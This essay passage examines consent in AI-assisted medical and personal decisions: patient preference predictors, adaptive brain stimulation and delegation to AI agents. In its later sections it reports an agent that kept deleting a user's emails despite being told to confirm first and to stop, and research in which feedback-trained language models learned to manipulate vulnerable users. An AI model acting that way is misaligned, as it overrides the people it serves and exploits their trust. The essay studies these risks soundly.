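Unlike Elaine, some patients cannot tell their doctors what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain, and six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. Her doctors asked her family whether to continue the feeding or let her die. S had left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

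The usual standard for making decisions for an incapacitated patient is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. Another standard is the patient's best interests. The review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that the patient's preferences matter under both. Researchers have suggested for more than a decade that software could predict those preferences better than relatives do.

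### How often relatives guess wrong

Nobody can check a guess about what an incapacitated patient would choose, so researchers test relatives on people who can still answer. They describe an imagined illness, ask the person which treatment she would want, and ask her relative to predict her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives, most often relatives. The representatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

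Relatives may be influenced by what they would want themselves. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study in which relatives' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect what they recommended. Relatives may also panic. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in Singapore at which one man recalled his mother's death. She had said she wanted a quiet death, but in the confusion of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing.

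Other patients have nobody to guess what they would choose. Six of the 15 people in the Singapore workshops could not name anyone they would trust to do it. Michigan and some other American states have no law that automatically lets a relative decide for an incapacitated patient, according to the University of Michigan's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care*.

### From surveys to personal records

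The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the first detailed proposal, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains how it would work. Researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and what treatment they would want in various medical situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. Doctors would enter S's details and receive a probability that she would want to continue the feeding.

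If most young women with S's background would refuse it, the model would predict that S would refuse it too, and the prediction would be wrong if she was unusual. Critics also object to the method even when the prediction is right, because they think a decision about S should follow her own values and not statistics about people of her age or race (*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*).

Earp and colleagues designed the personalised predictor, or P4, to meet this objection. Developers would fine-tune a large language model for one person by training it further on a small collection of text by or about her. For S this might include emails, social media posts, medical records and, with her permission, transcripts of conversations with her doctors. If she had planned ahead, she could also have answered questions about imagined illnesses or played a game that made her choose between, say,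 a longer life and a less painful one. The developers could give her medical answers more influence than her shopping history by repeating them more often in training.

The P4 would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be. Her family and doctors could ask it about her exact situation, and it could give reasons. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined P4 that cites an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as his friend's father had been. His relatives could then judge whether he had meant it. In most cases, relatives and doctors would still make the decision, with the prediction as one more piece of evidence.

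The P4 depends heavily on what people have recorded. If S wrote little about illness, her relatives could answer questions on her behalf, but her husband and parents would contradict each other, and the software would combine their answers into a number without resolving the disagreement. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records also often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients. Where personal data are thin, a fine-tuned model may fall back on the most common view in its original training text, which has its own biases. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found bias in a substantial proportion of GPT-4o's answers to questions designed to reveal it, including questions about advance care planning and where patients would prefer to die.

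### What the tests found

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first machine-learning predictor of this kind. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used information that hospitals are likely to hold, and a third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

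That is a modest achievement. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that 65.2% of older Swiss adults in a national survey wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811 people, a program that answered "yes" for everybody would have been right about 65% of the time. The partners did worse than the models, but that may be more because the partners predicted poorly than because the models predicted well.

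Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3% of their respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to hospital discharge after receiving CPR outside a hospital. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. A model trained on such answers would predict what people want when they misunderstand the treatment. Valid consent requires information, so even a perfect prediction of an uninformed choice would be a poor substitute for consent.

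Language models have had similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions about cancer treatment and asked it to predict the next 20. It was right 70.5% of the time. With only five answers to go on, this fell to 53%, barely better than a coin toss. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team tested GPT-4 on choices between donor kidneys, and it was right 80.0% of the time after seeing five of the patient's earlier choices. But the patients in both studies were synthetic. The researchers generated their choices from real patients' data, using a statistical model in the kidney study, and these choices may be more consistent than those of a frightened person in hospital. GPT-4 is also old, and newer models might do better.

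Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. They suggest that a medical version with something like 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives. In that study, however, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have got 68% right. The 85% is therefore not comparable with the relatives' 68%.

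In the Singapore workshops, which Sim and colleagues reported in December 2025, each of the 15 participants trained an AI agent to represent them. They told it what they valued in daily life and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided whether they would want CPR in each. They saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning only after deciding. They agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%.

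That figure includes nine cases in which the participant first chose the opposite, then sided with the agent. The agent matched the original choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. It may have helped the nine see what they really wanted, or it may simply have persuaded them. One woman said it gave her words for feelings she could not express herself, while another participant complained that it was too agreeable and never challenged him. Either way, 75% is the better measure of how well the agent predicted choices, because an incapacitated patient could not be persuaded to agree with it afterwards.

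All these studies predict answers to imagined situations, which may differ from what people choose when they are actually ill. Nobody will ever be able to check a prediction for S against the right answer. If the doctors stop feeding her and she dies, she cannot tell them they were wrong, and if she somehow recovered, her view might have changed along the way. Earp and colleagues point out that this is equally true of relatives' guesses. The lack of a right answer is still a reason to look at the two kinds of error separately. A wrong prediction of "continue" leaves time to reconsider, but a wrong prediction of "stop" does not. An overall accuracy of 70% could hide many errors of either kind.

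### Hospitals, doctors and patients

In October 2025, Belanger reported in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* that no hospital had yet deployed such a system. The AI researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was taking the first steps towards a pilot at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype of the P4. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (2026) may be the closest work in a hospital, but it studied conversations with emergency department patients who could still answer, rather than predictions of what patients would say.

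Doctors seem hesitant. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which German anaesthetists and internists worried that AI could not explain its decisions or treat patients as individuals, but also thought it might save time and reduce bias.

It is less clear whether patients would accept a predictor, because the available surveys mostly ask about relatives. In one survey, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred their representatives to decide, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 90%. Neither result shows that patients would prefer an AI.

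The Singapore participants disagreed about whether to trust the agent. One would have trusted it over relatives who might want her alive no matter what, while another trusted only the doctor. A third trusted the agent because she had trained it, but she wanted a human witness, since "it's just so cold when it's just me and the bot". They had volunteered for a study of AI and end-of-life planning, so they were probably more open to the idea than most people.

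### Is an accurate prediction consent?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) that predicted the patient's choices perfectly would settle the factual question, but it would not show that the patient had permitted anything.

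Tom would happily have sold his bicycle to his neighbour for £200 if she had asked. She would still be wrong to take it from his garden while he is out and leave £200 on the doorstep, because consent is something Tom has to give, and being willing to sell does not amount to giving it. On this view, hypothetical consent does not authorise anyone to do anything, however certain it is that the person would have agreed.

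Defenders of prediction can reply that medicine already relies on hypothetical consent. When S's husband says she would have wanted to die, he is guessing too, and few people think doctors wrong her by listening to him. Earp and colleagues add that a relative may know what a patient wanted without knowing why, and nobody then complains that the relative failed to respect the patient's autonomy. They think demanding more of software would be a double standard.

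An AI's forecast is the same sort of evidence as a relative's guess, but neither is consent. If S's husband may decide for her, it is because the law or S herself gave him that role. His knowledge of her is a reason to give it to him, but a neighbour who guessed better would not acquire the right to decide.

The bicycle example also differs from S's case because Tom's neighbour can wait until Tom comes home, while S's doctors must either feed her or stop, and she has consented to neither. When every option lacks the patient's consent, what she would have chosen is a good reason to prefer one of them. When Martin was unconscious after his accident, the surgeon could leave his kidney where it was, so a prediction that he would have donated it had to justify an operation he didn't need. Hypothetical consent is therefore better at guiding a decision that someone must make anyway than at permitting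 an act that could wait.

The patient's own answer should also replace the prediction as soon as the patient can give one. If S were sedated after surgery and likely to wake on Thursday, a prediction made on Tuesday would not justify a permanent choice that could wait until Thursday.

Earp and colleagues, who support the P4, say in a reply to the philosopher Schwan that it should recommend what fits a patient's deeper values, even when he would have chosen something else. For example, if a patient's terror of needles would have led him to refuse an injection that he knew would save his life, they think the P4 should not rule out the injection. This is humane, but it takes the P4 further from consent, because doctors would have to respect the patient's refusal if he were awake and had capacity. It also makes the P4 harder to test, since existing studies compare predictions with what people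 say they would choose, and there is no agreed record of people's deeper values.

A patient may also care how others find out what she wants. The philosopher Mainz, whom Earp and colleagues discuss, argues that many people have strong views about this. If S would have hated software reading her private messages, using a P4 that read them could treat her in a way she would have rejected, even if it correctly predicted her choice about feeding. Earp and colleagues therefore want the P4 to be voluntary. The simplest way to ensure this is to ask people whether they want it used while they still have capacity.

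### Authorising the AI in advance

Suppose S had signed a document, a year before her collapse, that let a P4 decide about her treatment if she lost capacity. She would have given actual consent in advance, though to a way of deciding rather than to the particular decision. People already do something similar when they appoint a relative without knowing what the relative will choose. If S understood the arrangement and nobody pressured her into it, it is hard to see why she could appoint her husband, who may be right two times in three, but not a system she had found more reliable.

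She would need to know how reliable the system was for her, because one with an average accuracy of 80% could still be very poor at predicting unusual people. She could answer some new scenarios without seeing the system's predictions, then compare them with her answers. One Singapore participant, whose agent had once recommended CPR after she had refused it, said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the agent.

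S would also have to state the scope of her authorisation. The Singapore agent handled only CPR, and one participant said she would accept CPR if she could return to normal but refuse it if she would end up on a tube in intensive care until she died. Permission to answer the question about CPR should not be taken as permission to decide about tube feeding, experimental drugs or euthanasia. S should say whether the P4 may decide or only advise, and which of her data it may use. Earp and colleagues want explicit consent for each type of data, and would let people exclude material such as social media posts more than ten years old that no longer reflect who they are.

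If the P4 predicts that S would want treatment stopped but her parents want it continued, the document should settle which prevails. Otherwise the doctors will face the same argument as before, with a prediction now supporting one side. Earp and colleagues accept that relatives may find it difficult to argue against a prediction. S could give the P4 priority over her parents' own wishes but let them challenge it with evidence it lacked, such as a conversation from the week before her collapse. She might also want her family's feelings to count. One widow in Singapore chose CPR in most of the scenarios, although she doubted it would work, so that her children would know that somebody had tried. A prediction that excluded her family's influence would have misrepresented her wishes.

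Software updates raise a problem that doesn't arise with human representatives. A company may replace the underlying model after S has tested and approved it, and the new one might give a different answer from the same records. Critics of the P4 note that small changes in a question's wording can affect a model's output. S could insist on the version she tested, but it would lack information about later treatments. It might be better to keep her answers to the test scenarios and check each updated model against them. If a new version matched fewer of her answers than the old one, it would need her approval before use. If she had already lost capacity, that version could advise her representatives but no longer decide for her.

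The authorisation should also allow for changes of mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. Nine of the 15 Singapore participants altered at least one setting during a single session. People also adapt to disabilities they once dreaded, and an interviewee told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that some people with severe spinal cord injuries report a better quality of life a year later than before. Regular renewal would catch some of these changes. Reminders are safer than a strict expiry date, as with advance requests for euthanasia, and an old authorisation could carry less weight. If the patient slowly developed dementia, the document would have to specify when the P4 should stop learning from what she wrote, which depends on how far she may revise her earlier wishes once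 she has dementia.

Some of these difficulties disappear if the software is used before the patient loses capacity. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft an advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve. If S had read "I would not want artificial feeding in a permanent vegetative state" and signed it, her doctors would have had her own decision and needed no prediction. The nine changes of mind in Singapore suggest that people may go along with a well-written draft, so they should answer the main questions themselves before seeing it. No directive covers everything, so a P4 might still have to fill the gaps.

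S can cancel her authorisation at any time before she loses capacity, but not afterwards, when the P4 begins to decide for her. Someone else, such as a relative she has named or a court, therefore needs the power to suspend the authorisation, and doctors must give that person or court time to object before acting on a decision to stop treatment.

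## Brain stimulation that adjusts itself and can change what the patient wants

Deep brain stimulation sometimes changes what a patient wants, unlike a patient preference predictor, which is meant only to identify it. If a patient later says she is glad she had the treatment, the treatment itself may have caused her approval.

### From fixed to adaptive stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. Doctors use it mostly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders that drugs no longer control. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, explain that most of the effects wear off once the stimulator is turned off, though this can take a few hours. The electrodes probably leave permanent scars.

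An ordinary stimulator delivers the current the doctor has set. An adaptive one also records signals from the brain and raises or lowers the current in response, without asking the patient or the doctor. Medtronic (2025) announced in February 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease, the first such system in the world for people with the condition.

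The main trial, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. They kept diaries of the hours when their symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements. The goal was for at least half of them to do about as well on adaptive stimulation as on continuous. In the two versions tested, 91% and 79% did. But the researchers chose the cut-off for "about as well" afterwards, and a patient could lose almost two good hours a day and still count as a success. An overview by Medtronic reports average gains of 1.3 and 0.6 good hours a day. Patients knew when they had switched to adaptive stimulation, so hope may explain some of the gain.

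The software is much more like a thermostat than a chatbot. One version changes the current when a brain signal crosses one threshold. The other uses two thresholds and holds the current steady while the signal is between them. Clinicians set the thresholds and the limits on the current. The device does not learn what the patient values or adjust the current to make her content, so she can understand fairly well what she is agreeing to. That would be much harder with a system that learned by trial and error which settings made her say she was satisfied.

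Patients have less control over even a simple stimulator than over a pill. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that a patient can stop taking a drug whenever she likes, but depends largely on her doctor to adjust a stimulator.

### A choice between mania and immobility

The best-known case of stimulation affecting a patient's judgement involved an older, non-adaptive device. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after his operation, the stimulation made him manic. He became chaotic and megalomaniacal, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to decide about his treatment. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator,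 his insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They could find no setting that controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms.

He could therefore live in a nursing home, lucid but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors asked him to choose while he was off stimulation, because he had capacity only in that state. He chose stimulation and was legally committed to the psychiatric ward, as he had wished.

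In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon argues that this choice should be respected. The man was competent when he made it, and he judged that losing control of his movements was worse than mania. Other people would choose differently. Glannon mentions Freud, who had painful oral cancer for years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end, because he wanted to think clearly. The Dutch patient was also unusually well informed, since he had lived in both states. Both his options were bad, but nobody was threatening him.

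Glannon argues that nothing in the case clearly suggests that the man's distress at being bedridden distorted his judgement, and that even if he was mildly depressed, that alone would not have taken away his capacity. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt more like himself when stimulated. The argument for following his choice does not depend on this suggestion, which *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls speculative because it does not come from anything the patient said.

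His decision resembles a self-binding directive like Jessica's, except that she asked to be treated when she became manic and he asked for a treatment that would keep him manic. Once the current was on, he could no longer competently change his mind. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors had to offer to switch it off at some later time, let his capacity return and ask him again. If he had competently refused this review in advance, Glannon would respect that too.

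This last step is harder to accept because it would turn a decision he could revisit into one he could not, even though revisiting it would take only a few unpleasant hours. If he demanded, while manic, that the doctors stop the stimulation, switching it off and asking him again would be an unusually good way to find out whether he meant it.

### How often stimulation changes people

Cases as extreme as this seem to be rare. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the research and found very little evidence that stimulation changes basic personality traits. They found somewhat more consistent evidence that patients felt better able to work, socialise and enjoy their leisure. But most of the studies were small, and only one was a randomised trial.

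Most studies also relied on patients' descriptions of themselves, which is a problem if stimulation affects how patients see themselves. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, researchers assessed 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Relatives reported that the patients had become less likely to think before acting. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also affect personality, so a study without a comparison group cannot show that the stimulator caused the change.

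In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists had inflated a "bubble" of concern about personality change from a small number of studies. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that the concern was exaggerated but argued that it should not be dismissed. That seems about right, because a study of average traits could easily miss a severe effect in one patient out of fifty. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists mania and its milder form, hypomania, among the most common psychiatric problems after surgery. According to Wilt and colleagues, doctors can usually deal with such effects quickly by changing the settings. Most patients need not expect a new personality, but a doctor should still tell them about the risk.

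Some researchers who work on adaptive devices share this concern. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of those interviewed raised effects on personality and identity. They thought it would be particularly hard to know what to do if a patient did not recognise that her mental state was causing problems.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert think a change in someone's values or self-image is not necessarily bad, since divorce or the death of a partner can cause one too. They would ask whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. This is a sensible question, but the patient answers it after their values or self-image have already changed.

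Removing a device can also go against what a changed patient wants. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. It did not stimulate her brain, but she came to regard it as part of herself. When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she tried to buy the implant but had to have it removed. Whatever she agreed to before the operation, she did not yet know what living with the implant would be like.

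### Choosing to become someone with different values

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In a transformative choice, a person cannot fully imagine the outcome beforehand, and the outcome may change what she values. Paul's main example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they value, and you cannot know what it is like without becoming one yourself.

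Paul thinks this is a problem for the usual account of rational choice, in which you compare how good each outcome would be for you and choose the best. You cannot work out how good life as a vampire would be, because you have never experienced anything like it. Even if you could, you would not know whether to judge it by your current values or the ones you would have afterwards. Paul suggests deciding instead whether you want to discover what the new life and your new preferences would be like.

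Richard Pettigrew replies that people often have to choose without knowing how much they will like the result. Someone considering brain stimulation can ask how similar patients felt about it and use their answers to estimate how she would feel. Paul worries that she would then be guiding her life by statistics about other people instead of by her own point of view. Critics of the patient preference predictor make a similar complaint, but a patient considering brain stimulation makes the decision herself and can ignore the statistics.

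Even if Paul is right, people may still be able to consent to a transformative treatment. If her argument ruled that out, it would also mean that nobody could validly agree to have a first child. A patient can understand that she may come to care about different things, which is one of the material risks, without knowing what that would feel like. Brain stimulation also allows a trial period, which Paul's example of becoming a vampire presumably does not.

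In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes deciding whose values should count by combining those of a person's past, present and future selves, much as a group might combine its members' preferences. Each self gets some weight, so the present one cannot simply ignore the others. However, people can reasonably disagree about the weights, which often determine the answer.

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman argues that expecting to be glad about a choice does not always show that it is the better one. If you expect to be glad tomorrow that you stayed in and worked tonight, that seems a good reason to stay in. But suppose the parents of a deaf baby are deciding whether to give the child a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, the child may grow up to have a good life shaped by deafness, and her parents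 will love the person she has become and be glad they refused the implant. Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable but would not show that refusing was the better choice. They would be glad because they had become attached to the actual child and her life, and they might have been just as glad if they had chosen the implant.

A patient's gladness after surgery can be good evidence even if it was expected. A patient who is glad that she can hold a cup again knows something about the benefits that she did not know before surgery. Her gladness is weaker evidence if it comes from the current lifting her mood, which would make her glad about almost anything.

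Suppose 90% of the patients who are better off after a treatment say they are glad, and so do 90% of those who are worse off. A patient's gladness is then no evidence of which group she is in. If only 30% of those who are worse off say they are glad, her gladness triples the odds that she is better off. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people would approve of a bad result, which a satisfaction survey alone cannot measure.

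According to *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, 98% of participants in the adaptive trial chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. They had tried both kinds, so this is decent evidence that they preferred the adaptive one. It is much weaker evidence that stimulation had not changed them, because they were receiving stimulation before and after the switch.

### A model in which the AI can change the person

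An AI system that tries to satisfy people raises the same question about whose values should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers usually train an AI to maximise a reward function, which scores each outcome to represent how much a person wants it. The usual methods assume that this function stays the same, but Carroll and colleagues let it change in a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

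The model has a set of situations the world can be in, a set of actions the AI can take, and a set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state includes everything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. A transition rule gives the probability of the next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action. The AI can therefore change the person as well as the world, and she may then score the same event differently.

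Suppose the process lasts two steps. The person starts in cognitive state θ₀, is in θ₁ when the second step begins, and ends in θ₂. The AI could add up her scores in at least three ways:

- **Initial preferences:** θ₀ scores both steps.
- **Current preferences:** θ₀ scores the first step and θ₁ scores the second.
- **Final preferences:** θ₂ scores both steps.

In an invented example, the software in Nora's stimulator plans two months ahead. It chooses once whether to keep her setting as it is, raise it a little or raise it a lot. Her values change only if it raises the setting, and then only once, at the end of the first month.

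| Option | Monthly score by her original values | Monthly score by her values after the first month | Initial total | Current total | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the setting | 5 | 5 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Raise it a little | 4 | 8 | 8 | **12** | 16 |
| Raise it a lot | −5 | 10 | −10 | 5 | **20** |

If the software follows her initial preferences, it should keep the setting. If it follows her current preferences, it should raise the setting a little, because she scores the first month at 4 and the second at 8. If it follows her final preferences, it should raise the setting a lot, even though she would have hated the result at the time she agreed to the stimulator.

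The last two criteria reward the software for changing Nora. If raising the setting a little had not changed her values, it would have scored only 8, and the software would have kept the current setting. The software can manipulate her without intending to, just by looking for the highest total.

Pettigrew's approach would combine the original and later scores. In a simplified version with these numbers, keeping the setting is best if Nora's later values get less than 25% of the weight. Raising it a little is best if they get between 25% and about 82%, and raising it a lot is best if they get more than that.

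Carroll and colleagues show that relying on a person's initial preferences can also go wrong. In one of their examples, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He does not want this, but would enjoy the theories if he came to believe them. If Bob already believes them when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him believing, and will draw him back in if he ever has doubts. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become one, and he will then hate being a poet.

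How far ahead the AI plans also matters. Judged by current preferences, converting Bob loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, so the total becomes positive at the third step. An AI that looked only one or two steps ahead would have no reason to prefer converting him. But a system that looks only one step ahead will, for example, show people clickbait, because it ignores the trust it loses later.

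Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious criterion lets the AI act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. It would protect Nora, since her original values favour keeping the setting. But it could also stop an AI from helping someone whose depression had convinced her that treatment was worthless.

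The model cannot distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can describe an influence that seems sinister in one story and welcome in another. Nora's scores would be the same whether the higher setting had cured a long depression or made her recklessly cheerful. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happened to her.

Later work suggests that the incentive is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, models could learn to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. The experiment shows, though only with simulated users, that a system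 can get good average ratings while exploiting a few of the users who give them.

### Consent from a changed person

Suppose Nora agrees to a year of adaptive stimulation, with a review after six months. By then she cares less about her work and more about parties, and she happily agrees to continue. If she has capacity, this is valid consent to the next six months. It is her body, and Meier and D'Sa insist that having a stimulator is no reason to presume that a patient lacks capacity. If only her original self could consent, she would be like Parfit's Russian nobleman, bound for life by an earlier self whose values she no longer shares.

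However, her later agreement does not justify the first six months, which were permissible only if her original consent was valid and covered the risk of a change like this. The review is also a poor check on whether the change was good for her, because she would still have said yes if the stimulation had harmed her in a way that made her like it.

Meier and D'Sa propose a better check: asking the patient twice, with the stimulator on and with it off. They imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease who also has bowel cancer. She has capacity in both states, but the stimulation lowers her mood. With it on, she prefers a simple operation that will not remove the cancer, but with it off, she feels able to face a harder one that might. If she had given the same answer both times, her doctors could have been fairly confident that the stimulation had not determined her choice.

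Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed when the answers differ. The doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest one. They could write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. Or they could change the options until she chooses the same one both times. Showing her the reasons is probably the most informative, but it takes a lot of time and may not settle anything. She is always either on stimulation or off it, so she can't judge between the two from a neutral position.

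Meier and D'Sa do not choose between the five. The best course probably depends on whether the decision can wait or be undone. If Nora wants to continue when the stimulator is on but to stop when it is off, her doctors could try a lower setting for a month and ask again. If she wanted an operation that would permanently destroy brain tissue, they would have good reason to wait until she gave the same answer with the stimulator on and off. The woman with cancer may not have time to wait for consistent answers.

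Nora can refuse to have the stimulator switched off for this check, and while she has capacity, her doctors can't insist. The check is also less suitable for people whose stimulator treats a psychiatric illness, because switching it off could cause extreme distress or put them in danger. An adaptive device varies its current while it is on, so the doctors should hold the current at a known level while they talk to Nora.

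Meier and D'Sa also think that effects that are reversible at first could conceivably become permanent after long stimulation. If so, Nora would gradually lose the state she needs for comparison, and the effects might become permanent without anyone noticing. The first review with the stimulator off should therefore come early, and she should agree to it before surgery. She could also name someone who knows her well to describe any changes to her doctors.

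The software should not use her answers at these reviews as its target. Her approval is some evidence that the treatment is going well if the software adjusts the current only to control her tremor. But if it adjusts the current to make her approve, her doctors will need other evidence, such as what she says with the stimulator off.

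## Standing permission for AI agents to take actions that cannot be undone

Nora's stimulator can only change a current, within limits her doctors set. Many people now give much wider powers to AI agents, which plan how to reach a goal and carry out the steps in the user's accounts. Suppose Priya, a self-employed caterer in Dublin, lets an agent use her email, files and bank account. She can easily correct most of its mistakes, such as a misfiled invoice. But she may never get back money it sends to a fraudster, or a file it deletes without a backup. If it accepts a settlement with a supplier on her behalf, she may be unable to reopen the dispute.

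*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. She plainly did not consent to those deletions. Consent is harder to judge when the user did say yes, but only to a general instruction weeks earlier, or without reading the question.

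### From single acts to open-ended trust

Priya can consent to each act separately. For example, the agent asks whether to pay €840 to a named supplier, and she says yes. If the request is accurate and she reads it, her consent is much like Martin's consent to his operation.

Priya can also consent to a class of acts, such as paying any invoice under €1,000 from a supplier she has used before. People do this whenever they set up a direct debit. She has to understand the limits of the class, but not every payment within it, and she may not foresee everything the limits allow. If a fraudster takes over an old supplier's email account and sends a bill for €950, the agent could pay it without exceeding its authority, even though the fraudster has no right to the money.

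Finally, Priya can let the agent manage her finances at its discretion. People give accountants similar discretion, and a patient might give it to software that predicts which treatments she would choose. Priya's permission can be valid if she knows roughly how the agent makes decisions and can cancel the arrangement. But if she cancels, she cannot recover money the agent has already spent.

The vaguer an instruction is, the less plausibly it covers a permanent act. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, imagines someone who tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot passes the work to other robots, which prepare to throw some of her things away. Most people would not expect tidying to include that. An open-ended instruction is therefore best read as covering routine steps the user can reverse, not permanent ones she never mentioned.

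### A proposal for delegation rights

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that a bank or shop should not be able to block an agent that its own customer has authorised, provided the agent has passed an independent safety check and the customer's authorisation meets certain conditions.

The authorisation should be explicit, so that Priya knows which agent she is authorising, what data it will see, what it may do and for how long. It should be granular, so that she can allow one task without another, and task-specific, so that permission to compare prices does not become permission to pay. She should also be able to revoke it without closing her account. Revoking it would cancel the agent's access and stop any actions still waiting to run. Zhang and Xu think that without effective revocation, delegation would begin to resemble handing over the account.

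The agent would need separate confirmation for some actions even under a valid authorisation. Zhang and Xu list irreversible transfers, deletion of important data, legally binding submissions, changes to security settings, and messages that seriously affect other people. Priya could also check a record of what the agent did and under which permission.

Zhang and Xu support their proposal with an economic model of bargaining between users, agent companies and platforms, but they say the model does not prove these particular rules are best. The rules are sensible for another reason, which is that they follow the ordinary conditions for valid consent quite closely. Their practical weakness is that the more finely Priya divides her permissions, the more often the agent has to ask her to confirm something, and a confirmation protects her only if she reads it.

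### Scope creep

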